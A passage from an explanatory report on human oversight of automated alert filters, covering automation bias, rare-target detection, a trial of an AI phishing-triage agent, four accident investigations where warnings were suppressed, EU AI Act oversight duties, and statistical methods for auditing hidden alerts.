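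Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage than misses partly because people notice them more readily. If so, a filter that removes false alarms could make the operator more willing to trust both an alert and the absence of one, even though the operator has learned nothing new about what the filter misses. This is an inference, since no one in these experiments worked with such a filter.

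The students with the miss-prone alarm overlooked only 5 per cent of the failures that it missed. But they had three advantages that a security analyst with a good filter lacks: they could always look at the gauge, they knew the alarm was poor, and failures were common.

Even a careful analyst who bases their reliance on how often the filter is right to stay silent will get too favourable a picture of it. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts with ten attacks, the filter was right about 99.8 per cent of the alerts it closed, but a filter that closed all 1,000 would be right 99 per cent of the time. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a 2025 meta-analysis, makes a case for giving brain scans lower priority when the AI finds no bleeding, because fewer than 2 per cent of such scans in a typical emergency department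 would contain a bleed. That may be reasonable for scans that a radiologist will still read later. But the figure depends heavily on how rare bleeds are, and a hospital that wants to close those scans unread needs to know what share of all bleeds they contain.

### Complacency, bias and lost practice

Reliance becomes complacency when people check an automated system less than they should and so miss its failures. Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's advice replace one's own search for evidence. It leads to errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice.

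*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. People whose only task is monitoring usually catch the automation's failures. Complacency is also worse when the automation has been consistently reliable than when its reliability visibly varies.

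Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Practice alone does not cure complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias, which also occurs in teams. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both depend on where attention goes. An operator with four screens and one reliable filter gains something from every look at a screen but almost nothing from checking the filter. More experience with a good filter reinforces the operator's sense that checking it is rarely useful. Training that exposes people to failures can make them check more, but it doesn't give them more time, and its effect may fade over months in which the filter seems to work.

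Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object to the word "over-reliance" because it assumes a cause. An operator who fails to react when no alarm sounds may have trusted the alarm too much, been busy, or reasonably taken the silence as evidence that nothing was wrong. A reminder to be less trusting would help only in the first case. In triage, a filter's owner can mistake a shortage of time or information for excessive trust.

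The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. Research on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. Bainbridge noted that requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

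Bainbridge's other concern was loss of skill. Operators who no longer control a process by hand get worse at it, yet they must take over when the automation fails, which is when the process is hardest to control. They also know less about its current state because they have not been handling it. In alert triage, the equivalent skill is recognizing harmless activity. An analyst who has closed a thousand alerts about ordinary software updates can spot an unusual one, but a new analyst who receives only the alerts a filter marked as suspicious may never see the ordinary ones.

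### When real problems are rare

Complacency concerns trust in a machine, but people also miss rare targets when no machine is involved. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this low-prevalence effect in 2005, when the miss rate in the laboratory search task mentioned earlier roughly quadrupled as targets became rare. Evans and colleagues then found a similar gap among specialists reading mammograms.

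*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between conditions in which 1 to 30 per cent of trials had a target and conditions in which about half did. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one. This criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. People's ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The shift was not reliably smaller in professionals than in novices.

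The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. Analysts seldom get feedback so quickly, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate the problem for them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and broaden their definition of a category as its members become rarer.

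Most of the studies used prevalences of 2 to 5 per cent, which is high for security work. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied rarer items using data from a mobile game about airport screening. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Detection seems to depend on how often the particular item appears, so an analyst who often finds password theft could still overlook a type of attack that occurs once a year.

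Filtering makes real alerts more common in the queue and rarer among the alerts it closes. In the example with 1,000 alerts, the share of real alerts in the queue rose from 1 to 8 per cent, so analysts should find it easier to stay attentive. Among the closed alerts, the share fell to about 0.2 per cent, and a better filter would lower it further. Anyone who reviews the closed alerts is therefore searching for rarer targets than they would be without the filter, and knows that the filter has already classified all of these alerts as harmless.

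Many attempts to counter the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including making people wait before answering and using eye tracking to show them which parts of an image they had not looked at. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in 10 per cent of the displays. Adding 50 displays with a known T, each followed by feedback, improved detection in the original 250. The students also searched longer before answering that there was no T, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

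The extra displays raised the share containing a target from 10 to 25 per cent, and a later experiment suggested that this increase helped more than the feedback did. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. When students had to look for both T and O, however, the benefit went mainly to whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Planting examples of password theft among closed alerts might therefore keep reviewers watching for password theft without helping them notice a new technique. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 study, found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having a second person read each image.

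### When the AI says "benign"

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) is the most direct test of these ideas in security. It comes from Microsoft, which sells the agent. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. In the trial, 167 outside analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported to the security team as suspicious, five of which were malicious. A control group worked without the agent. A second group saw the emails the agent had flagged before the others, along with its verdicts and short explanations. A third group saw the emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI was involved.

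The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some. In each queue, one malicious email carried a "not malicious" verdict, with an explanation borrowed from a harmless email of the same type, and one harmless email carried a "malicious" verdict. The table gives the share of emails that analysts called malicious:

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts shown the verdict | Control group |
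|---|---|---|
| Malicious, flagged | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, cleared | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 54% | 83% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and they spent about 50 per cent more time on malicious emails than the control group did. But they missed 46 per cent of the malicious emails that the agent had cleared, while the control group missed 17 per cent of the same emails.

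Part of this apparent automation bias was sensible. The analysts knew that 95 per cent of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and they earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so an analyst should overturn a "not malicious" verdict only if the evidence is almost five times more likely from a malicious email than from a harmless one. Without the agent, and with a fifth of emails malicious, an analyst should call an email malicious if the evidence leans that way at all.

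The averages in the table also fit a change of criterion better than a loss of ability. For emails the agent had cleared, they imply a d′ of about 1.2 with the verdict and 1.3 without it. Analysts could tell malicious emails from harmless ones about as well with the verdict as without it, but they needed more evidence to call an email malicious, as happens when targets are rare. The order of the emails may have contributed, because the cleared ones always came last.

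Microsoft's product does not show analysts the emails it clears. Bono supports this practice, arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway, so reviewing those emails adds very little protection. Judging by the trial's own numbers, the loss is larger than this implies. At the error rates Bono built into the queues, analysts who read only flagged emails would catch 70 per cent of the malicious ones. If they also read the cleared emails, they would catch about 81 per cent, roughly the same as the control group. Even biased reviewers caught more than half of the attacks the agent missed, all of which would go undetected if the system closed the emails unread.

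The argument for closing the cleared emails unread is that it saves time. Bono's times, which add up only if they are in minutes, imply about 13 minutes for the five flagged emails and 37 for the 20 cleared ones. Finding each additional malicious email among the cleared ones would take around 70 minutes of reading, compared with less than four minutes for each one found among the flagged emails. A company could reasonably decide to spend that time on the finance director's inbox but not on ordinary junk mail. Bono's main result, 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute, depends mostly on skipping the cleared emails and assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. If the agent's errors are included and a fifth of emails are malicious, the gain is about threefold.

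Radiologists who formed their own opinion first have done better with a fallible AI than without it. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) tested a commercial tool on X-rays of children with brittle bone disease, for whom it was much less accurate than expected. It found 86 per cent of fractures but correctly cleared only 57 per cent of images without one. Radiologists alone were better than the tool, and radiologists with the tool were better still. When they changed an initial decision to match the AI, the change was usually correct.

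These radiologists examined every image, so the arrangement doesn't reduce the amount of reading. They agreed with one another more after consulting the AI. The researchers welcomed the consistency, but a second reader is a weaker check on the first if they agree because both consulted the same software.

How a system labels benign alerts may also affect how carefully the supervisor checks them. *The message matters* (2024) tested written messages beside mammograms in a search task where cancers were rare. People relied too much on the messages whatever the wording, but they missed fewer cancers when a definite message appeared only for suspected cancer than when every image carried a verdict. A "no cancer" label apparently discourages searching more than no label does, so supervisors might check low-scoring alerts more carefully if a triage system leaves them unlabelled than if it marks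 them "benign".

### Do explanations and confidence displays help?

An explanation helps a supervisor catch an error only if it gives them something to check. In Bono's trial, the wrongly cleared emails came with fluent explanations that did not obviously conflict with the email, and analysts still missed nearly half of them. The trial could not measure the effects of the explanation and the verdict separately, since the same group received both. Together they accounted for 13 to 22 per cent of the productivity gain, and the shorter queue accounted for the rest.

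In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) observed explanations in ordinary use. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's security centre for 14 months and built an AI assistant that looks up records and drafts a report. In the last four months, other analysts could use it on real alerts. They reused its output in more than 90 per cent of the closing reports for those alerts, and the researchers concluded that ease of checking influenced this reuse more than accuracy did. The assistant laid out its evidence as an analyst would, and later added screenshots of the web pages it had consulted.

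The published rate of reuse does not show how many reports were wrong, or whether analysts opened the screenshots before copying the text. Banstola and colleagues estimated that the heaviest users saved 30 to 50 per cent of their time, an estimate based partly on the analysts' own reports of how long manual work took. Analysts became more comfortable trusting the assistant the more they customised its instructions, but customising a report's layout does not make it more accurate. Most of the analysts were students who had taken the job partly to learn, so the centre has a particular reason to watch for the loss of practice that Bainbridge described.

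The evidence for confidence displays is weaker, and a badly designed display can mislead. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose showing analysts whether the model's uncertainty about an alert is high, medium or low. Their "high" band covers probabilities of attack from 45 to 55 per cent, and a safety rule escalates any alert in that band even if it falls below the cut-off. But their cut-off is about 9 per cent, so no alert in the band can fall below it and the rule has no effect. The display would also label an alert with an 8 per cent chance of being an attack "low uncertainty", even though it is a close call under that cut-off. They have not yet tested the display on people.

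### What the law expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

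Many of the triage systems described so far fall outside these rules. The Act does not count software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, which excludes ordinary suppression by design. It covers AI used as a safety component in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, so a learned alarm filter in a power station's control room could qualify. But under its preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components, which leaves out most security triage. The high-risk list includes AI that sorts emergency calls or emergency patients, and AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. Such devices could include software that silences heart alarms or screens scans. Aircraft systems come under aviation law instead.

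An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The requirement to remain aware of automation bias relies on an approach that has not worked well in experiments. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent the bias. Bono's analysts had been told how often the agent wrongly cleared an email, which is more than many overseers know, but they still missed almost half of the malicious emails it cleared.

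Overriding is a harder question because people can't reverse a decision they don't know about. Article 14 does not explicitly require a person to review every output, and a hospital could argue that its staff oversee the filter as a whole. That argument is plausible if staff can search and reopen closed alerts, see measured error rates and change the cut-off. It is weak if the software deletes the alerts it hides, or if staff have no time to open the closed alerts they can access. Regulators and courts have not yet settled how much access is enough.

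The power to switch off the filter may also be less useful than it appears, because a team that reads 500 alerts a day would then receive all 10,000, and some of its analysts may never have worked without a filter.

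## What have investigators found when hidden or relabelled alerts preceded a disaster?

In three well-documented accidents, engineers had blocked, delayed or cut off a warning to prevent false alarms. In a fourth, the alarms reached the staff, who decided they were false. Investigators also found other causes for all four accidents.

### Korean Air 801: a warning confined to a ring

Early on 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 from Seoul flew into a hill about three miles from the airport in the US territory of Guam. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. Guam's radar facility had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which compares the altitude each aircraft reports with a map of the terrain. If an aircraft is too low, or soon will be, the system alerts a controller with a sound and an on-screen message, and the controller must warn the pilots.

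The system originally covered a radius of 55 nautical miles, but it produced many alerts that controllers considered false. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore wrote software that blocked every alert within 54 miles of the radar, and the facility began using it in February 1995. This left a one-mile-wide ring, far from the airport, with less than 4 per cent of the original area. In its report on the crash, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the US National Transportation Safety Board wrote that FAA representatives described the block as a temporary way to reduce nuisance warnings, but that the agency could not explain its specific reasons.

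A temporary block may be reasonable if someone is responsible for removing it. FAA inspectors recorded this one in July 1995, but only as an "informational" item that required no action. New software in April 1996 kept the block, and the inspectors did not mention it in their next report, four months before the crash. Pilots would not normally have known about it, because the FAA does not usually tell them when it blocks this warning.

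Investigators simulated the system with its original settings and found that it would have alerted the controller 64 seconds before impact, as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time to prevent the crash.

But the crew had already switched to the control tower's radio frequency, and the tower had no working radar display. The radar controller would have had to contact the tower controller, who would then have had to radio the crew. When the alert would have started, the radar controller was talking to another centre, and that conversation went on for another eight seconds. The controller was also supposed to be monitoring the flight but was not. A second, cruder warning system did show an alert on another screen from six seconds before the crash until at least 23 seconds after it, and the controller did not react. That alert had no sound, so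 the blocked one might have worked better.

The NTSB named the crew's errors as the probable cause. The glideslope, the radio beam that guides aircraft down at the correct angle, was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, staying above a set altitude at each one. The captain briefed the others inadequately and flew the approach incorrectly, and the first officer and flight engineer did not check the captain's flying effectively. The aircraft passed one checkpoint almost 800 feet too low. In the last few minutes, the crew made conflicting remarks about whether the glideslope was working.

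The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000), a letter to the FAA, adds that the captain expected to see the runway and had landed there in good visibility a month earlier. The captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to the crew's errors. The NTSB listed the blocked warning and the FAA's poor management of the system as contributing factors in the accident.

The FAA restored full coverage 17 days after the crash, with settings adjusted to reduce false alerts. Controllers still received about 18 nuisance alarms a day, a rate that would have produced about 16,000 between February 1995 and the crash. The NTSB thought the one real alert would probably have made the controller aware of the danger. That is plausible on a night with light to moderate traffic, but a controller who had dismissed thousands of false alerts might have been slow to believe it.

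### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened next:

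| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
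| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted an object's movement from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was walking across the road. It also never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

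The lost history probably mattered more than any later delay. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away. A rough calculation suggests it could have stopped in about 140 feet within Uber's limits on automatic braking, so a correct prediction at that point would have left enough room.

The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then began a one-second pause, which Uber called "action suppression". During the pause, it held off braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. That was a sensible concern on a public road, where a driver behind may not be able to stop in time. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit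 the test car from behind, although unnecessary braking may not have caused these crashes.

The system could have alerted the operator as soon as the pause began, while it checked the hazard, but it did not. By contrast, an airliner's cockpit has to show clearly when the crew has suppressed an alert. After the pause, the system calculated that even its maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision. Its design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before the collision.

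An alert one second earlier might not have helped much, because the operator looked up at about that time anyway and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before impact. Immediate braking would have helped more. Judging by the recorded speeds, braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to between 30 and 35.

Uber had also disabled another safeguard, the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies feared that the two sets of radar would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, and found that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Its automatic braking would have avoided the collision in 17 versions and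 cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The last glance down began six seconds before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. The operator had been trained to intervene in emergencies, and the NTSB ruled out poor knowledge of the system as a factor.

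The NTSB considered such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times. The company had recently reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. It recorded its operators on video but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

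After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable. It also kept Volvo's safety systems on and put a second person back in each car.

### Air France 447: a stall warning that stopped during the stall

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigator, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot who took over raised the nose too far. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. To recover from a stall, a pilot must lower the nose to reduce this angle, called the angle of attack.

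The stall warning depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack. These are reliable only when enough air flows past them, so if all three measured airspeeds fall below 60 knots, the system treats the angles as invalid and the warning stops. The BEA says this rule was meant especially to prevent spurious warnings. It must have seemed safe, because an airliner moving that slowly is normally on the ground.

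The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds as the stall developed. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The measured speeds became invalid and the warning stopped, although the stall was worse than when the warning began.

From then on, the warning could mislead anyone who relied on it. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning returned. Raising the nose, which was the wrong action, made the speed readings drop and the warning stop. On at least two occasions, the pilot responded to the returning warning by pulling the nose up.

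The same rule had already shortened a warning just after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was flying much faster than 60 knots, but some readings from the blocked probes briefly fell below that. The check could therefore fail both when the speed readings were wrong and when the aircraft was in a deep stall.

The pilots' manuals did not explain how the stall warning worked. They had practised stalls at low altitude, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. Neither pilot mentioned the warning during the 54 seconds. The Flight Safety Foundation suggests that they thought it was spurious, or mistook the aircraft's shaking for a sign of flying too fast. Crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss the warning, which moderate turbulence can trigger briefly at cruising altitude.

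An uninterrupted warning would have come too late to prevent the stall, and the two pilots had already failed to respond to nearly a minute of warnings. It might have helped the captain, who returned from a rest break at about the time the warning stopped. The BEA thought the repeated stopping and starting may have made the situation considerably harder for him to analyse, but it also judged that it was "doubtless already too late" to recover control.

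The BEA attributed the accident to the loss of reliable speed readings, the pilots' unsuitable control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall. It attributed that failure to a combination of the warning's design and airlines' stall training. According to Flying's *The Final Chapter*, the BEA also recommended reviewing how the warning works at very low speeds. On a pilots' forum, Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012) quote a European certification rule under which a stall warning, once started, must continue until the angle of attack falls back to about where the warning began. Under that rule, the warning would stop when the pilot corrected the problem.

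### Marshall: a leak that staff explained away

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured near Marshall, Michigan. Staff at the control centre in Edmonton received alarms for more than 17 hours, none of them hidden by software, and attributed them to column separation, in which a pocket of vapour forms in the pipe.

Column separation looks much like a leak at first. The leak detector compares the oil entering the pipe with the oil leaving it, and when the pumps restart, some of the oil goes into filling the pocket. Once the pocket fills, the pressure recovers, whereas a ruptured pipe keeps losing oil. Enbridge therefore required operators to shut a pipeline down if they could not resolve the separation within ten minutes. The Tyee's *Enbridge Oil Spill* (2012) traces this rule to a 1991 rupture in Minnesota that went undetected for hours.

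The rupture occurred during the last minute of a planned shutdown. According to the NTSB, the control centre received a severe leak alarm within five minutes. An analyst attributed the alarm to column separation, and it soon cleared, as such alarms do once the oil stops flowing. The next shift's operator and one of its two leaders were not told about the alarm.

That shift restarted the pipeline at 4:04 the next morning, and the leak alarms returned. The staff kept pumping for about an hour, partly because one operator had pointed out a draft procedure that allowed pumping for more than ten minutes in some cases. Oil was entering the pipe at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the receiving terminal had collected only 71,062 gallons since the restart. The operator suspected that the last shift had drained the line, but added "or else I'm leaking" as the other possibility.

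The analyst told the shift leader that the alarm was "false" because the leak software was unreliable during column separation. A supervisor advised another attempt, which lasted about half an hour. Afterwards the operator said, "Something about this feels wrong." Another supervisor had approved a third attempt when a gas utility worker called at 11:17 a.m. to report oil on the ground. Enbridge began closing valves around the rupture within five minutes.

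The staff had some grounds for their explanation. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that this pipeline had three column separations in the previous 12 months, and quotes a pipeline safety expert's estimate that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. At that rate, the analyst's dismissal of the first alarm was understandable.

The later evidence should have made a leak seem more likely. If the initial odds were 99 to 1 in favour of a harmless cause, and an hour of pumping without any recovery in pressure was 100 times more likely with a leak, the two explanations would then be about equally likely. A rupture would also do far more harm than a delayed delivery. But the staff's theory of column separation was hard to disprove. It explained the low pressure and the missing oil, and it implied that the leak alarm was unreliable, so further alarms did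 not count against it. Column separation usually occurs where a pipeline changes elevation, but the ground near Marshall was fairly flat.

The two restarts pumped about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, or 81 per cent of the 843,000 gallons that spilled. Treating the first alarm as a leak could have prevented most of the spill, but not the rupture, which the NTSB attributed to cracks that had grown in corroded parts of the pipe. By the time the NTSB published its report in 2012, the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

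The NTSB said widespread failures at Enbridge had allowed the rupture and the long release, and it blamed inadequate training for the control centre's failure to recognise the leak. Canada's National Energy Board also found that the company had not followed approved procedures. The NTSB (2012) issued 19 new recommendations, six of them to Enbridge.

### Four ways to lose an alert

| Accident | Mechanism | What ended it | What an effective alert might have changed |
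|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air 801 | Permanent inhibition | The FAA restored the system after the crash | A controller would have had 64 seconds to get a warning to the crew |
| Tempe | Lost history after relabelling, then a delay | A one-second timer ended the delay | The car could have braked sooner, and perhaps stopped |
| Air France 447 | A validity check | Speed readings rose above 60 knots | The captain would have heard a steady warning, probably too late |
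| Marshall | Human reinterpretation | Someone outside the company reported oil | Most of the oil might have stayed in the pipe |

The block at Guam had no end date, and it hid alerts by location whether they were true or false. With an expiry date, someone would have had to justify renewing it. The delay in Tempe was limited to one second, but relabelling had already used up most of the available time, and one second was most of what remained. Designers therefore have to compare a delay with the time typically left when the system recognises a danger.

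The Airbus check also ended automatically, but it depended on a measurement that the emergency pushed out of range. Engineers can look for this flaw by working out what each sensor would read in the worst situation the alarm is meant to detect. A test in normal flight would not reveal the flaw, because the speed would never fall below 60 knots.

Removing a filter would have made no difference at Marshall. Enbridge had a time limit that could have exposed the mistake, but the staff who wanted to restart the pipeline could convince themselves to extend it. Someone who had not already accepted the explanation would have been better placed to make that decision.

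In both Guam and Tempe, an organisation had weakened an automatic safeguard while depending on a person who was not watching closely, so neither could compensate for the other. An attentive controller might have noticed the aircraft's descent without an alert, and an attentive operator could probably have avoided the pedestrian.

### What accident reports cannot show

This section includes these four accidents because an alert went missing before each disaster, so they cannot show how often suppression causes harm. Suppose 1,000 plants suppress a noisy group of alarms and 1,000 similar plants do not. The plants that suppress alarms have five disasters, three of them after the system hid an important alarm. The others have ten, because operators overlook real alarms among the false ones. Someone who collected only disasters involving hidden alarms would find three cases that seem to count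 against suppression, even though suppression halved the number of disasters.

Accidents chosen for excessive alarms would instead support suppressing alerts. At Three Mile Island and Milford Haven, operators had trouble because they received too many alarms. Investigators also have no reason to examine a flight that landed safely because a controller, undisturbed by nuisance alarms, noticed that it was too low. The block at Guam may have prevented some accidents in this way during its two and a half years, or none, and it is impossible to tell which from the crash report.

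Estimates of what an alert would have changed are also uncertain. The 64 seconds at Guam came from a simulation, and the conclusion that this was enough time assumes that two controllers and a tired crew would have responded promptly. A list of contributing factors does not show how much each one mattered, so attributing all 228 deaths at Guam to the blocked warning would be wrong.

Hindsight also makes the right interpretation look more obvious than it was. Readers of the Marshall report know from the first page that the pipe broke. The staff didn't have that information, and they were aware that column separation had occurred on the same pipeline only a month earlier.

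Accident reports are better evidence of how a safeguard can fail than of how often it does. The single case of Air France 447 is enough to prove that a check meant to remove false stall warnings can also remove a true one. To estimate how often that happens, investigators would also need records from flights on which nothing went wrong.

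## How can wrongly hidden alerts be found?

The owner of a triage system can examine hidden alerts before anything goes wrong, which accident investigators usually cannot do. If the system keeps its closed alerts, the simplest check is to have a person investigate a random sample of them from scratch.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a reviewer checks n randomly chosen closed alerts and finds no real ones. If a share p of all closed alerts is real, the chance of that result is

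(1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to about 5 per cent when np = 3. The team can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the real share is below

3 ÷ n

If a team checks a random sample of 300 closed alerts and finds no real ones, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the closed alerts are real. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

That is a weak result when real alerts are rare. In the example of 10,000 alerts a day, the filter closes about 9,491. One per cent of those would be 95 real alerts a day, but only ten arrive. Ruling out a filter that closes half of all attacks would take about 5,700 clean checks.

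The filter in the example does much better than that, with only about 1 real alert in every 19,000 it closes. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one, a team would have to check about 57,000 closed alerts, which is as many as the filter closes in six days. At a minute each, the checks would take 950 hours. At 100 checks a day, the team would need more than a year and a half.

These figures also depend on reviewers never making mistakes. If reviewers recognise only 60 per cent of the real alerts they check, the limit after a clean sample rises from 3 ÷ n to 5 ÷ n, and the number of checks needed from 57,000 to 95,000. The low-prevalence effect would probably make reviewers miss even more real alerts.

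Random checks are still worth making because they can reveal a large failure that nobody suspected. If a faulty update made the filter close the alerts for all ten attacks each day, 100 checks a day would probably expose the failure within about four weeks.

### Checking where mistakes are more likely

A team can find more mistakes per check by looking at closed alerts just below the cut-off. Under the bell curves assumed earlier, the 450 most suspicious alerts that the filter closes each day include about half of the real alerts it closes. The team would need about 5,200 checks in this group for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one real alert, compared with 57,000 across all closed alerts.

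These checks miss attacks that score far below the cut-off. An attack that closely resembles a routine software update, for example, may score near zero. The team should therefore check some low-scoring alerts too. If it reads one in ten of the alerts near the cut-off and one in 100 of the others, it can estimate how many real alerts were hidden by counting each one it finds near the cut-off as ten and each one it finds elsewhere as 100.

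Sampling each alert type separately lets a team check rare types more often. Suppose the filter closes 20 alerts a day about new administrator accounts. A daily random sample of 100 closed alerts would include one of these about every five days. If the team instead reads five of them every day, it will check 300 in two months. But a team with 50 alert types would need 250 checks a day to do this for all of them. The team could also overlook an attack that leaves one harmless-looking alert in each of several types.

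### Tests that do not depend on rare events

A security team can also insert test cases, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. For example, it can run a harmless imitation of password theft on a spare laptop and see whether the alert reaches an analyst. At an industrial plant, a technician can feed a false high reading into the alarm system to run the same kind of check.

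Planted tests need far fewer cases because the testers know every case should get through. If 60 out of 60 do, the rule of three puts the miss rate for such cases below 5 per cent. But the tests cover only problems that someone thought to imitate, and a staged attack may be easier to recognise than a real one. The team also has to keep the tests out of the filter's history. Otherwise, a system like AACT, which scores alerts by how often analysts investigated similar ones, could temporarily become more sensitive to whatever the team had just tested.

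Planted cases can also test the reviewers. If reviewers recognise only 12 of 20 attacks planted among the closed alerts, a sample in which they find no real attacks is weaker evidence than it appears.

Before a filter goes live, the team can run it silently beside the existing human triage. The analysts handle every alert without seeing the filter's verdicts, and the team examines each alert that they judged real but the filter would have closed. This adds little work because the analysts are reading the alerts anyway. But if they dismiss an attack that the filter would also have closed, the comparison counts the closure as correct. The trial also doesn't test the filter on attacks that first appear after the trial ends.

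When an attack is discovered another way, the team can search the closed alerts for the accounts and machines involved. This method uses real attacks, including types that nobody thought to test. It cannot reveal attacks that remain undiscovered, and the evidence may arrive months late. If the system deletes closed alerts after 30 days and the company typically discovers break-ins after 90, the alerts from the break-in will usually be gone by then.

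A separate detector can provide evidence sooner. Suppose it finds 40 attacks that each set off an alert, and the filter passed 36 of those alerts to analysts. This suggests the filter closes about a tenth of alerts about real attacks. The estimate will be too low if both systems tend to miss the same attacks, as they might if they were trained on the same analysts' decisions. A detector that uses different data, such as network traffic instead of laptop records, is more likely to make different mistakes.

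### The bank that stopped testing

For years, U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, tested alerts just below its cut-offs. It stopped after the tests revealed a serious problem.

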